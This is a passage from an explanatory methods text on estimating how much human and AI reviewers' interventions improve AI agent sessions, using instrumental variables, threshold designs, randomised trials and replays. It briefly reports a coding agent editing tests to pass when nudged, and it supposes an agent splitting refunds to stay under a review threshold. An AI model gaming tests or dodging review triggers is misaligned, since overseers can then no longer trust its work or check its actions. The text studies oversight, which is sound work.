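One of these, the exclusion restriction, requires that reviewers affect the outcome only by deciding whether to intervene. But strict reviewers might also be slower, or write clearer feedback when they reject something. Even a small side effect matters because the analyst divides it by the difference in intervention rates. If that difference is 0.3 and the strict reviewers' slowness prevents three successes per hundred sessions, the estimate falls by 3 / 0.3 = 10 points, from 20 to 10. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest running the same analysis with review time as the outcome. If strict reviewers are slower, the analyst can't attribute the whole difference in success to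 their interventions.

The remaining condition, monotonicity, requires a strict reviewer to intervene wherever a lenient one would. It fails if reviewers worry about different things. Suppose one reviewer trusts the warehouse and intervenes at 90% of the warned steps and no others. Another distrusts the agent and intervenes at 70% of the warned steps and 40% of the rest. The second intervenes more often overall (55% against 45%), but her sessions succeed less often (62.5% against 63.5%). Dividing the difference in success (−1 point) by the difference in intervention rate (0.1) gives an estimated effect of −10 points, although interventions help on average at both kinds of step.

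The analyst can sometimes detect such a failure by estimating the two success rates separately. For this pair of reviewers, the estimates are 130% with an intervention and 140% without, which are impossible. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend checks of this type, but expect them to find only gross violations. They also point out that, with many reviewers, the condition can be weakened to require only that, for each case, those who would intervene are stricter on average than those who would not. In one study of judges who ruled on the same cases in panels, disagreements in ranking were common but too mild to bias the estimates much.

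It may not be clear which reviewers of AI agents are strict. *The Role of Mandated Mental Health Treatment in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) avoids the word "leniency" for judges who order treatment as part of probation, because treatment could count as either lenient or strict. Similarly, a reviewer who edits many actions may seldom take over, so reviewers may need to be ranked separately on blocks, edits and takeovers.

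If there are many reviewers and the analyst measures each one's strictness from only a few dozen sessions, every decision noticeably affects the measure used to analyse that same session, and some of the original confounding returns. Under simple assumptions, the remaining bias is roughly the bias of the raw comparison divided by F, a statistic that measures how clearly the reviewers differ. The raw comparison in the hidden-warning example is 30 points too low, so the estimate would be about 3 points too low at F = 10 and 15 too low at F = 2. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend an estimator that leaves each session out when calculating that session's measure of strictness. In the patent data, the standard method's standard errors were roughly a quarter to a third as large, which made its biased estimates look much too precise. If one reviewer handles every session in a shift, the analyst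 should leave out the whole shift and calculate standard errors by shift.

### One reviewer for a whole session

The single-step calculation gives the wrong answer when the same reviewer handles every step, because her strictness also affects later decisions. Suppose each session has two flagged steps, strict reviewers intervene at 65% of them and lenient ones at 35%, and each intervention adds 10 points. Strict reviewers again achieve 6 more successes per hundred sessions than lenient ones. An analyst who looks only at the first step divides 6 by 0.3, the difference in intervention rates, and gets 20 points, twice the true effect.

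Dividing by the difference in total interventions per session, 1.3 against 0.7, gives the correct 10 points. But it would also give 10 if the first intervention added 20 points and the second added nothing, because the assignment provides only one comparison, which isn't enough to estimate two effects separately.

*Dynamic LATEs with a Static Instrument* (Ferman and Tecchio, 2023) shows that estimates can even have the wrong sign when the treatment is irreversible, such as a completed training programme. A permanent takeover by a reviewer fits this setting. Suppose strict reviewers take over half of all sessions early. Lenient reviewers never take over early, but take over 40% of sessions late, all of which a strict reviewer would have taken over early. An early takeover adds 10 points to a session's score and a late one adds 20, perhaps because by then the reviewer has seen what the agent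 gets wrong. Takeovers therefore raise the average score by 0.5 × 10 = 5 points under strict reviewers and 0.4 × 20 = 8 points under lenient ones. Dividing the difference in scores by the difference in takeover rates gives an estimated effect of (5 − 8) / (0.5 − 0.4) = −30 points, although both kinds of takeover help.

Ferman and Tecchio offer a correction that subtracts the effect of late treatment, but it relies on measuring the outcome after each period. A refund session usually has only one outcome, at the end.

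A better solution is to assign a reviewer at random at each step. *Dynamic Local Average Treatment Effects* (2024) shows that, with two periods and a separate instrument for each, the data identify the effect of treatment in one period alone among people who comply when encouraged in that period only. The effect of treatment in both periods is harder to isolate, because the simplest comparison mixes it with the effects of single treatments. But changing reviewers between steps may make reviews worse, because each new reviewer has to read the session from the beginning.

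If a company can't split sessions between reviewers, it can still estimate how often sessions would succeed if everyone reviewed as strictly as the strict group. In the hidden-warning example, success would rise from the current 63% to 66%. This comparison of whole sessions needs random assignment but not the other two conditions, because it includes everything strict reviewers do differently. It can help with decisions about training or hiring reviewers, but it doesn't give the effect of any single intervention.

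### Review triggered by a risk score

Company rules can also create a comparison when every reviewer is equally strict. Suppose software sends a refund to a reviewer if its risk score is 70 or more and lets the rest through. Refunds that score 69 and 70 should be almost the same, apart from the review. If the success rate is 71% just below the threshold and 74% just above it, and reviewers intervene in 20% of the refunds just above it, the effect of an intervention is 3 / 0.2 = 15 percentage points.

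This is called a regression discontinuity design. Reviewers can act on phone calls without biasing the estimate, provided the facts behind those calls are as common at 69 as at 70. The design also works where positivity fails. If software blocks every refund at or above the threshold, the jump still measures the effect of blocking at the threshold.

The result applies only to refunds that score near 70 and, where people review them, only to those in which a reviewer would intervene. It may be of little use for refunds that score 95, where review probably matters most. The method also needs a lot of data, because only refunds close to the threshold count. To measure the 3-point jump with a standard error of 1 point, the analyst would need about 4,000 refunds on each side of the threshold.

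The comparison fails if anyone can steer cases across the threshold. For example, an agent that has learned that large refunds trigger a review might split one into two smaller payments. The analyst should check whether an unusual number of refunds fall just below the threshold. She should also check whether anything else changes there. If a shop also holds every refund above 70 for an extra day, the comparison measures the combined effect of the delay and the review. In longer sessions, a review at one step can change the risk scores at later steps, so the jump in outcomes at the threshold may include the effects of later reviews.

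## Randomising some interventions in deployment

Comparing strict and lenient reviewers relies on chance variation that the company did not plan. A company that controls its review software can instead randomise whether some interventions happen. What the reviewers know cannot then bias the comparison at those steps, but some sessions go without help that a reviewer wanted to give.

### Why a coin flip removes the confounding

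In the hidden-warning example, suppose the software flips a fair coin at each of 1,000 flagged steps, and the reviewer intervenes only if the coin lands heads. Half of the steps carry a warning, and heads is equally likely with or without one.

| Coin | Steps with a warning | Steps without one | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads: intervention | 250, of which 50% succeed | 250, of which 90% succeed | 70% |
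| Tails: no intervention | 250, of which 20% succeed | 250, of which 80% succeed | 50% |

The log still has no record of the warnings, but the difference between the two groups is the true average effect of +20 points.

In symbols, let e(Hₜ) be the probability of an intervention that the software uses after history Hₜ. The random number generator has no information about the unrecorded signal Uₜ or the possible futures Oₜ beyond that history, so

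P(Aₜ = 1 | Hₜ, Uₜ, Oₜ) = e(Hₜ).

This implies sequential ignorability, and positivity holds if e(Hₜ) is always above 0 and below 1. The probability can depend on anything in the log. For example, a shop might use 0.5 for small refunds and 0.8 for large ones, as long as the analyst weights the sessions by these known probabilities. The argument requires reviewers to follow the random assignment.

The software should store the probability with each decision. Athey, Imbens and Ji point out in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) that recommendation systems already choose content partly at random, but technology firms often don't log the probabilities because calculating them for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation. A review system has only a few options at each step, so calculating and storing their probabilities takes almost no computing resources.

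Even when interventions are randomised, one session can affect another. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) lists the absence of such effects as a separate assumption, which can fail in settings such as a social network. It could also fail if reviewers share a queue, since every extra intervention in one session leaves less time for the others. An experiment that adds a few interventions a day might show a benefit that would shrink if reviewers had to intervene at every flagged step.

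### Micro-randomised trials in health

Health researchers developed repeated randomisation of this kind for phone apps. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes trials in which an app chooses at random, often hundreds of times, whether to send a participant a prompt. This balances unobserved variables between the moments with a prompt and the moments without one. For example, bad moods will be about as common in both sets of moments, even though the app can't detect them.

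One of their examples is HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. Five times a day for 42 days, it sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, a suggestion to move briefly with probability 0.3, or nothing with probability 0.4. Each participant could therefore be randomised up to 210 times. The main outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The researchers thought 15 minutes might be too short for people to act on a suggestion, and an hour would add too much unrelated variation.

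An analyst of AI agents has to make a similar choice. Whether the agent's next tool call produces an error can be measured quickly and precisely, but a company cares about how the session ends. Qian and colleagues warn that a short-term gain may not last, because someone who walks after a suggestion may walk less later in the day. Likewise, a correction may prevent the next error without making the agent more likely to finish the task.

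As with the blips, the effect of an intervention at one step depends on which interventions may follow it. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) discusses a smoking study in which a participant who gets a prompt can't get another for an hour. The comparison is therefore between a prompt now and either a later prompt or none within the hour.

A company can also randomise between kinds of intervention. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, a 60-day trial of text messages, participants had an equal chance each day of getting one of six kinds of message or none. A review system could randomise in the same way between a rejection, a correction and no intervention, which would give separate estimates of the effects of rejections and corrections.

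### The Stanford experiments

In *Knowing When to Intervene* (November 2026), Sawarni and colleagues at Stanford adapted the micro-randomised trial to AI agents. Their main experiment used τ-bench Retail, a test in which an agent handles orders for simulated customers. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, the software recorded the proposal and the history, then randomly chose, with equal probability, whether to send the proposal to a reviewer or execute it directly.

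The reviewer was a language model, GPT-6 Luna. It received the store's policy, the conversation and the proposed call, but could not query the database. It could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The researchers ran 114 tasks and 114 variants of them ten times each with two agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, for a total of 2,280 sessions per agent.

They used two kinds of estimator. For the effect of one review when later reviews remain random, they used a doubly robust estimator with the known probability of one half, so wrong outcome predictions could not bias it. Few sessions match the policies behind the other two effects, a review with no later reviews and the gain from a whole policy. A session with ten proposals, for example, has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting no reviews. For these effects, the researchers fitted structural nested models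 and then calculated the value of each policy π as

V(π) = E[Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) × b(Hₜ; π)].

The calculation starts with each session's actual outcome. It adds the effect of a review wherever the policy would have included one but the coin flip led to none, and subtracts that effect wherever the coin flip led to a review the policy would have skipped. For instance, if a successful session had two reviews that the policy would have skipped, and each raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the session counts as 0.8 instead of 1.

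Reviews raised GPT-5 nano's success rate on average, for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The evidence was clear for order cancellations and changes to the items in an order, but the interval for changes of payment method included zero. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect on calls that read data was close to zero, although reviewing its requests for account details helped.

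The researchers checked their model's estimates for nine review policies by running each policy directly in 456 new sessions with GPT-5 nano. One policy, for example, reviewed only requests for order details, and reviewed all of them. Both methods found a gain for all nine policies, and their 95% intervals overlapped every time. This is encouraging, but the check could miss errors of several points, because with 456 sessions the interval for a success rate near 50% is about ±4.6 points. Modelling is useful because the same 2,280 randomised sessions can be reused to evaluate many other policies, while running these nine directly took 4,104 sessions.

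A second experiment ran 3,096 sessions per agent in ToolSandbox, where agents operate a simulated phone. The score gives partial credit for incomplete tasks. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls to time and calculation tools raised the score by an inconclusive 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing calls to one tool in that group, which builds a timestamp from a date and time, raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A company that looked only at the group average could miss a tool worth reviewing.

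However, the researchers examined 49 groups of tool calls and did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. If reviews had no effect in any group, about two or three of the 49 intervals would still exclude zero on average. A strict correction would widen the timestamp interval to roughly −3 to 16 points. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a separate trial, with the comparisons chosen in advance.

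The same design can measure the harm an intervention does. In a third experiment, a coding agent that had failed some tests received either a neutral note or one that encouraged it to break the rules by editing the tests. The second note raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when the agent had one attempt left.

GPT-6 Luna saw only recorded text, so these experiments don't test human reviewers with private information. The agents were also small models, and a stronger agent might gain less from review. The estimates for whole policies and for reviews with no later reviews also rely on the structural nested model being correct. The doubly robust estimates don't rely on this assumption, but they measure the effect of a review in a system that then reviews half of all later proposals at random, which few companies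 would do.

Whether interventions can be randomised in live sessions is also a practical question. Arena, a platform that ranks AI models, already uses millions of real agent sessions to compare agents causally, but it compares the agents' components rather than reviewers' decisions.

### Four designs and what each one costs

A company can randomise every flagged step, or only the steps where reviewers would make a particular decision. This choice determines which effect the company learns. The table gives the results for 1,000 flagged steps in the hidden-warning example, if half of the eligible steps get each option. Under current practice, 630 of the 1,000 sessions would succeed.

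| Design | Success rates compared | Estimate, with 95% interval | Change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin decides at every flagged step | 70% and 50% | +20 ± 5.9 | −30 |
| Withhold half of the interventions reviewers intend | 58% and 32% | +26 ± 8.4 | −65 |
| Add interventions at half of the steps reviewers would leave alone | 82% and 68% | +14 ± 7.5 | +35 |
| Run half of the sessions without review | 63% and 50% | +13 ± 6.1 | −65 |

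In the second and third designs, the reviewer should record her intention before the software reveals the coin flip. Otherwise the result of the flip could influence what she says she intended.

Added interventions are easier to justify than withheld ones because no customer loses protection, but they only identify the +14. They also need a clear definition. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong with a refund can still ask for a photograph of the parcel, but she can't correct an error she hasn't found. A company should therefore choose a specific act, such as requesting more evidence, and interpret the estimate as the effect of that act.

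To estimate the +26-point effect, the company has to withhold some interventions that reviewers would make. It can do this without asking reviewers what they intend to do, by hiding a random half of the flagged steps from them. The visible steps then succeed 63% of the time and the hidden ones 50%. Reviewers intervene at half of the visible steps, so the effect per intervention is (63 − 50) / 0.5 = +26 points. This calculation assumes that a review without an intervention doesn't affect the outcome, which would be false if waiting for approval made customers give up.

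The last design is a holdout, in which the software randomly chooses at the start which sessions will run without review. The difference in success between the reviewed and unreviewed sessions estimates the gain from current review practice over no review. Qian and colleagues recommend randomising once at the start when the question is about a strategy for the whole study, as in one trial that compared two ways of setting people's daily step-count goals. A holdout is especially useful for long sessions because it guarantees that some have no interventions. If a fair coin decided whether to intervene at each step of a 50-step session, practically no session would be free of them. But a holdout can't show which interventions produced the gain.

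Withholding fewer interventions reduces the harm but also the precision. If the company withholds a tenth of the intended interventions, it loses 13 successes instead of 65, and the interval widens from ±8.4 to ±13.7 points. Spreading the same number of withheld interventions over a longer period reduces the harm per week and gives the same precision, provided the agent and its tasks don't change during that period.

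For a comparison of two success rates, p₁ and p₀, with n steps in each group, the 95% interval is approximately

± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n].

With 500 steps per group and rates of 70% and 50%, this gives the ±5.9 points in the table. Halving the interval takes four times as many steps. The company needs about 90 steps per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point effect. For the same chance of detecting the 3 points that reviewers' choice of steps adds, it needs about 4,100 per group, comparing their choices with an equal number of random interventions. These figures apply to sessions with one flagged step each. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* includes a sample-size calculation for repeated randomisation with yes-or-no outcomes.

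The groups don't have to be the same size. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) optimises the probabilities before data collection to minimise the error for the policies a firm expects to evaluate. A company considering slightly less review, for instance, should mostly keep its present practice and rarely withhold interventions. It may also want to randomise more often at rare kinds of step, because in the Stanford data the estimates for tools that agents seldom used were too imprecise to be of much help.

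### Steps where withholding is unacceptable

Withholding help is easier to defend when nobody knows whether it works. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test agents together with their reviewers, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This is a reason to test whether review helps. Review could still be useful, because a person and an agent together can do worse than the person alone but better than the agent alone.

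This uncertainty can't justify every experiment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents can make mistakes that are costly or impossible to reverse. If a reviewer sees that an agent is about to delete a customer's only backup, a better estimate doesn't justify letting it continue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that companies let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for irreversible or high-impact ones. A company can use the same distinction to randomise interventions only on low-risk, reversible actions.

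Under a rule of this kind, the HeartSteps app never sent a suggestion when the phone's sensors indicated that the participant might be driving. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) explains that the effects estimated in such trials apply only to moments when randomisation was possible. A shop's reversible steps might include issuing store credit that it can cancel, drafting a reply without sending it, or changing code on a separate branch. An experiment on those steps wouldn't measure the value of reviewing payments that the shop can't recover.

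Sometimes only the reviewer knows that a step is dangerous. She should be able to exempt it from randomisation, but only before the coin flip. The exemption then can't depend on how the coin lands, so the comparison among the remaining steps is still valid. However, it estimates the effect for those steps only. If reviewers in the hidden-warning example exempted every warned step where they meant to intervene, the experiment would leave out the interventions that help most, and the average effect over the other 600 steps would be about 13 points.

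For irreversible steps, a company can still randomise additional protection, such as a second reviewer, or compare two kinds of intervention. It can also insert known-bad outputs among the actions awaiting approval and measure how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. The software can discard these planted actions even if a reviewer approves them, so they do no harm. The catch rate alone doesn't give the effect of review, which also depends on how often the agent makes such errors and how often reviewers block good actions.

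### Reviewers who depart from the assignment

A coin flip makes the assignment random, but reviewers may not follow it. Suppose the coin decides whether reviewers should intervene at each of the 1,000 flagged steps, and they intervene anyway at 40% of the warned steps where it lands tails. Those 100 interventions raise the success rate in the tails group from 50% to 56%.

| Analysis | Estimated effect |
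|---|---|
| Compare the groups as the coin assigned them | +14 |
| Drop the 100 steps where reviewers departed | +12.5 |
| Compare steps by what reviewers actually did | +9 |
| Divide the first difference by the difference in intervention rates | +17.5 |

The true average effect is +20. Dropping the steps where reviewers departed from the assignment brings back confounding, as does comparing steps by the actual decision, because reviewers departed only where they had a warning. The first comparison, which trialists call intention-to-treat, correctly measures the effect of the assignment, which is smaller than the effect of the interventions themselves.

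The last row uses the coin as an instrument. Reviewers intervened at all the heads steps and a fifth of the tails steps, so the estimated effect is 14 / 0.8 = 17.5 points. This is the correct average effect for the steps where reviewers would follow the coin either way. It is below 20 because those steps include fewer warnings.

Departures from the assignment are harder to handle when a session has several steps. To identify single-step effects, *Dynamic Local Average Treatment Effects* requires that nobody can get the treatment without being assigned to it. It proves that a weaker condition, that assignments never push anyone in the wrong direction, is not enough. To meet the stronger condition, review software would have to disable the reject button whenever the coin lands tails, which is another reason to confine the experiment to reversible steps. The log should also record every departure,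 including those outside the software, since a reviewer who can't reject a refund might phone the bank instead.

### Combining a small experiment with a large log

Analysing ordinary and randomised sessions together biases the estimate, and the bias is large when most sessions are ordinary, as they will be at most companies. Suppose the shop has 10,000 ordinary flagged steps, which give a confounded estimate of −10 points, and 1,000 randomised ones, which give the correct estimate of +20. Pooling all 11,000 gives −7.3 points, with an interval of ±1.8, which is narrower than the interval from the randomised steps alone.

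In *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, Jung and Yang (2026) measured this problem on one simulated dataset and two benchmarks with partly simulated data. They combined trials of 300 to 3,000 cases with 15,000 heavily confounded observations. Naively pooling the two gave a mean squared error 8.6 to 184 times that of the trial alone. The ratio rose with trial size because a larger trial has a smaller error but doesn't reduce the bias from the observations.

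A more cautious approach is to test whether the two estimates agree and pool the data only if they do. *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (2025) describes a method that does this and otherwise relies on the experiment. But a small experiment often can't detect a moderate bias. If the log were wrong by 5 points instead of 30, an experiment with 500 steps per group would detect the bias only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, the analyst would pool the data and keep most of the bias. In Jung and Yang's simulations, a version of this approach never improved on the trial alone, and its squared error was sometimes about twice as large.

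*Adaptive Combination of Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (Cheng and Cai, 2021) replaces the yes-or-no decision with weights that move towards the randomised estimate when the data show bias in the observational one. Tuning the weights also requires randomised data, and *Combining Observational and Randomized Data for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2022) points out that this is a problem when the experiment is small.

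Another option is to use the experiment to correct the log. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, do this in four steps:

1. Estimate the effect for each kind of case from the log, as if there were no confounding.
2. Give each case in the experiment a score that averages to the true effect. With a fair coin, the score is 2Y after an intervention and −2Y otherwise.
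3. Fit a simple function, such as a straight line, to the difference between these scores and the log's estimates.
4. Add that function to the log's estimates for all cases.

If the experiment covers the same steps as the log and the analyst wants only the overall average, the correction just reproduces the experiment's estimate. It becomes useful when the experiment covers fewer kinds of case than the log. Suppose the shop randomises only refunds below $100, and the estimated effect for those refunds is −10 points from the log and +20 from the experiment. For refunds of $100 to $500, the log estimate is −4 points. If that estimate is also 30 points too low, the effect on larger refunds is +26 points.

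The method depends on that condition. The warehouse might phone more often about expensive items, so the error for larger refunds could be 40 points and the true effect +36, and we couldn't detect this from the data. Kallus and colleagues argue that assuming a simple form for the error is still a weaker assumption than assuming no error at all. They also assume that being in the experiment doesn't change the outcome, which would be false if reviewers paid less attention because their decisions might be overridden by a coin flip.

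The safest use of the log is to improve predictions, while the randomised sessions determine the effect. The analyst trains a model on the ordinary sessions to predict outcomes, then puts its predictions into a doubly robust estimator for the randomised sessions. Confounding may make the predictions wrong, but the errors cancel on average because the randomisation probabilities are known. If the predictions explain half of the variation in outcomes, they roughly halve the variance of the estimate, and the margin of error from 500 steps per group would fall from ±5.9 points to about ±4.2.

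Jung and Yang's estimator combines this idea with a correction based on the mix of cases in the log. Across 45 settings, its mean squared error ranged from 0.40 times that of the trial alone to about the same. The gain was generally largest for small trials, and the error fell by roughly half for trials of 300 cases. The case-mix correction contributed little in most of these settings, and it can introduce bias if the log covers a different mix of cases from the trial and the analyst reweights them wrongly. Neither part would help in the hidden-warning example, where all the flagged steps look the same in the log and so it can't be used to predict which will succeed.

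Differences between settings can also distort a pooled estimate even without confounding. Liao and colleagues warn that data from different regions or periods may reflect different causal mechanisms. If a company replaces its agent in June, sessions from May might still help predict outcomes, but an analyst who pools them with an experiment from July has to assume that interventions help both agents equally.

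Finally, an experiment can help an analyst choose the sensitivity parameter for steps where a company can't randomise. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) proposes using randomised trials to put a lower bound on the strength of confounding. In the hidden-warning example, the experiment's interval runs from about 14 to 26 points. The bounds from the ordinary log don't reach 14 until Λ is about 1.9, so the analyst can rule out smaller values. She could use at least 1.9 for irreversible payments if she thinks reviewers' private information influences those decisions at least as strongly. However, 1.9 is only a lower bound, and the true value of Λ in the example is 4.

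## Replaying sessions without the intervention

A company can also study interventions through replays, without withholding any interventions from real customers. In a replay, software restores an agent and its tools to their state just before a reviewer intervened, lets the agent continue without the intervention, and scores the result. This is often possible with agents, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to her condition before an operation to see how she would have done without it.

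Replay could help a manager judge whether a particular rejection was right, because it starts from that session, whereas an experiment gives only averages. But to give the right answer, the replay has to reproduce everything that would have affected the outcome, including facts nobody logged.

### How to run a replay

For the refund session, a replay takes five steps:

1. Before the reviewer decides, the software saves a snapshot of the conversation, the proposed refund and the state of every tool.
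2. The analyst later restores the snapshot in a sandbox, a copy of the shop's systems in which refunds move no money and emails reach nobody.
3. The proposed refund goes ahead, and the same version of the agent continues until the session ends.
4. The analyst repeats this several times, because the agent's choices are partly random.
5. She grades each ending by the rule used for real sessions, and subtracts the average from the real session's outcome.

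The customer's recorded messages are of little use once the agent takes a different path, so the replay needs another source for her replies. The software behind *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, restores and verifies a fresh copy of the saved state for each run. If a task involves a user, a simulated one responds live to what the agent does in that run.

Saving and restoring can be quick. In *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, saving a snapshot took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring one took 9.7. But the snapshots held only the agent's files and transcript, not its running programs or open tool sessions. If the agent had started a test server before the snapshot, the server might not be running in the replay.

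Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that a snapshot can easily omit information needed to reproduce a run. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, and used a fixed script in place of an agent. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position of the random number generator, and adding it removed every difference. An analyst should therefore compare replays with how the original sessions actually continued, because agreement among replays is weak evidence that the snapshot is complete.

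The final grades in that test never differed, so this fault would not have biased an estimate of the average effect. For that estimate, replays only need to reproduce the probability of each outcome. But nobody has measured whether such faults change the results when a language model replaces the script.

Ordinary logs rarely contain snapshots. The analyst can sometimes rebuild a state by repeating every recorded action from the start, if the tools still give the same answers and the company can still run the same model. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes an automatic check that rates the replay of each recorded decision as possible, degraded or impossible and lists the missing evidence. If the analyst can replay only some sessions, the estimate applies only to those.

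The analyst also has to decide who reviews the later steps of a replay. If a second reviewer would catch most faulty refunds anyway, leaving her out of the replay makes the first reviewer appear to prevent far more losses than including her would. If the replay has no later reviewers but the real session did, comparing the two mixes the effect of one intervention with the effect of all the later ones.

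Replaying each step more than once narrows the confidence interval, but only to a limit. In the hidden-warning example, with 500 intervened steps, one replay of each gives a 95% interval of about ±5.4 points for the effect, and five replays give ±4.4. Further replays can't bring it below about ±4.2, because each session has only one real outcome. Replaying each step five times with the reviewer's intervention as well, and comparing the two sets of replays, would give ±2.5.

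### When the sandbox lacks the warning

In the hidden-warning example, 80% of the sessions where reviewers intervened carried a warning, and the success rate across all the sessions with an intervention was 58%. Without the intervention, sessions succeed 20% of the time if they carry a warning and 80% of the time if they don't, so a faithful replay succeeds 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32% of the time. The estimated effect is therefore 58 − 32 = +26 points, which is the true effect where reviewers intervened. Withholding interventions at random would give the same figure.

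Now suppose that neither the sandbox nor the grader reflects the facts behind the warnings. Every session then continues as if nothing were wrong, and 80% of the replays succeed. The estimate becomes 58 − 80 = −22 points, which is even worse than the −10 from the raw log.

| Warned sessions whose facts the replay includes | Success without the intervention | Estimated effect | Replays of sessions nobody interrupted |
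|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | +26 | 68% |
| Half | 56% | +2 | 74% |
| None | 80% | −22 | 80% |

The last column can be used to check the replay. Sessions that reviewers left alone originally succeeded 68% of the time, and their replays should succeed equally often because there was no intervention to remove. If 80% succeed, the replay fails to reproduce something that affected the original outcomes. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, since two errors can cancel, and a replay might be accurate for ordinary sessions but not for the unusual ones in which reviewers intervened.

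Replaying sessions with the intervention as well reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the sandbox without warnings, sessions succeed 90% of the time with the intervention and 80% without it, so the estimated effect is +10 points. The estimate has the right sign, but it measures the effect of intervening when there is no warning.

Where to supply a missing fact depends on what it affects. Without the rejection, the refund session probably ends with a full refund to the customer's card. A grader with only the transcript would call that a success, because the agent followed the policy and the carrier had scanned the parcel. The grader also needs to know that the box was empty, which makes the refund a loss.

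Other facts change what happens next, so the simulated world has to contain them. If a colleague had warned the reviewer that the payment system was failing, the sandbox's payment system would have to fail too. A simulated customer who mailed an empty box should not be able to send a photograph of a broken grinder inside it.

The replayed agent should not receive the warning. The original agent had no information about the call from the warehouse, and a replayed agent that is told about an empty box may refuse the refund on its own, which would make the reviewer's rejection look unnecessary.

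These requirements are easier to meet than recording everything reviewers knew. If the warehouse opens every returned box, the grader can use the contents whether or not anybody phoned the reviewer. But some signals have no such record. For example, a simulated user that lacks the real user's unstated preference for a brand of toothpaste would accept the wrong one.

### Replay studies of failed runs

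Most replay studies start from a failed run and look for a correction that would have made it succeed. One reason is that people often can't tell from a transcript where a run went wrong. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 failures in which human annotators had labeled the decisive step, and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several approaches, each with its own errors.

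Their system uses a language model to guess where a team of agents went wrong, edits the plan or message at that point, and reruns the team from there. On two sets of assistant tasks, 18% and 28% of the failed attempts then succeeded. On a set of math problems, with different agent software, 49% succeeded. In the assistant tasks, the reruns confirmed or refuted only 30 to 60% of the guesses.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries up to three replacements for each step and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. This method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in mathematics, coding and web research. For web research, a language model predicted the outcome of each corrected run, which was not carried out. The researchers checked 30 of these repairs by hand in each of two benchmarks and found about 91% and 86% correct. The model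 that proposed repairs was also given the right answer. Without that answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on one web benchmark and 6 on the other.

A reviewer in a live session has no answer key, so these repair rates are weak evidence of what she could achieve. Some of the repairs also reflect luck, because agents sometimes recover without help and a second attempt can succeed by chance where the first failed.

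In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often a rerun succeeds by luck, without a correction. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. To test a correction, they restored the state before a step, replaced the agent's action and ran the agent from there five times. As a placebo, they did the same with the agent's original action, then subtracted the placebo's success rate from the correction's.

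They kept only runs that failed consistently. When they restarted those runs from random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations still succeeded. If every rerun had that chance independently, at least one of three reruns would succeed 62% of the time without any correction. Of 13 language models that tried to correct the failed runs, the best reached a success rate of 55.8%, which was 51.3 percentage points above its placebo.

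A second experiment comes closer to live review. Five AI supervisors watched 87 recorded runs, 62 of which would fail, without knowing the outcomes. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor could let it proceed or replace it, but could replace only one action per run. In the failing runs, the supervisors raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. In the succeeding runs, their average effect was between 0 and +0.8 percentage points, although one supervisor intervened in 8 of the 25.

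Including successful runs matters because interventions can ruin them, and studies that replay only failures can't detect this. However, Canale and Soulis chose the mix of failures and successes themselves and kept runs whose outcomes barely changed on repetition, so the results don't estimate the average benefit of review in ordinary work. The supervisors also based their decisions only on the record they read, with no outside information, such as a phone call, that the simulation lacked.

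GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the better models at correcting failed runs afterwards, gained 45.2 points that way but only 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. An analyst who asks reviewers to correct old sessions could similarly overestimate what they would achieve live.

### Rescued and ruined sessions

If the agent is not random, replay can show which sessions an intervention rescued and which it ruined, which a log cannot. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on the model Qwen3-14B through simulated household tasks and sometimes gave it outdated or missing information about its surroundings. From the same state, one copy of the run carried on while another first looked around again. They set the model to always choose its most likely next word, so the difference between the two endings came from the extra look.

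They then used such pairs to train a rule for deciding when an agent should look again. Across 300 test runs, the rule raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, a net gain of nine successes. In the runs with the most outdated information, the gain was 9.33 points, or seven successes out of 75. The rule never interrupted a run in which the information was correct. These numbers are small, but they suggest replays can help decide when to intervene as well as measure the effect.

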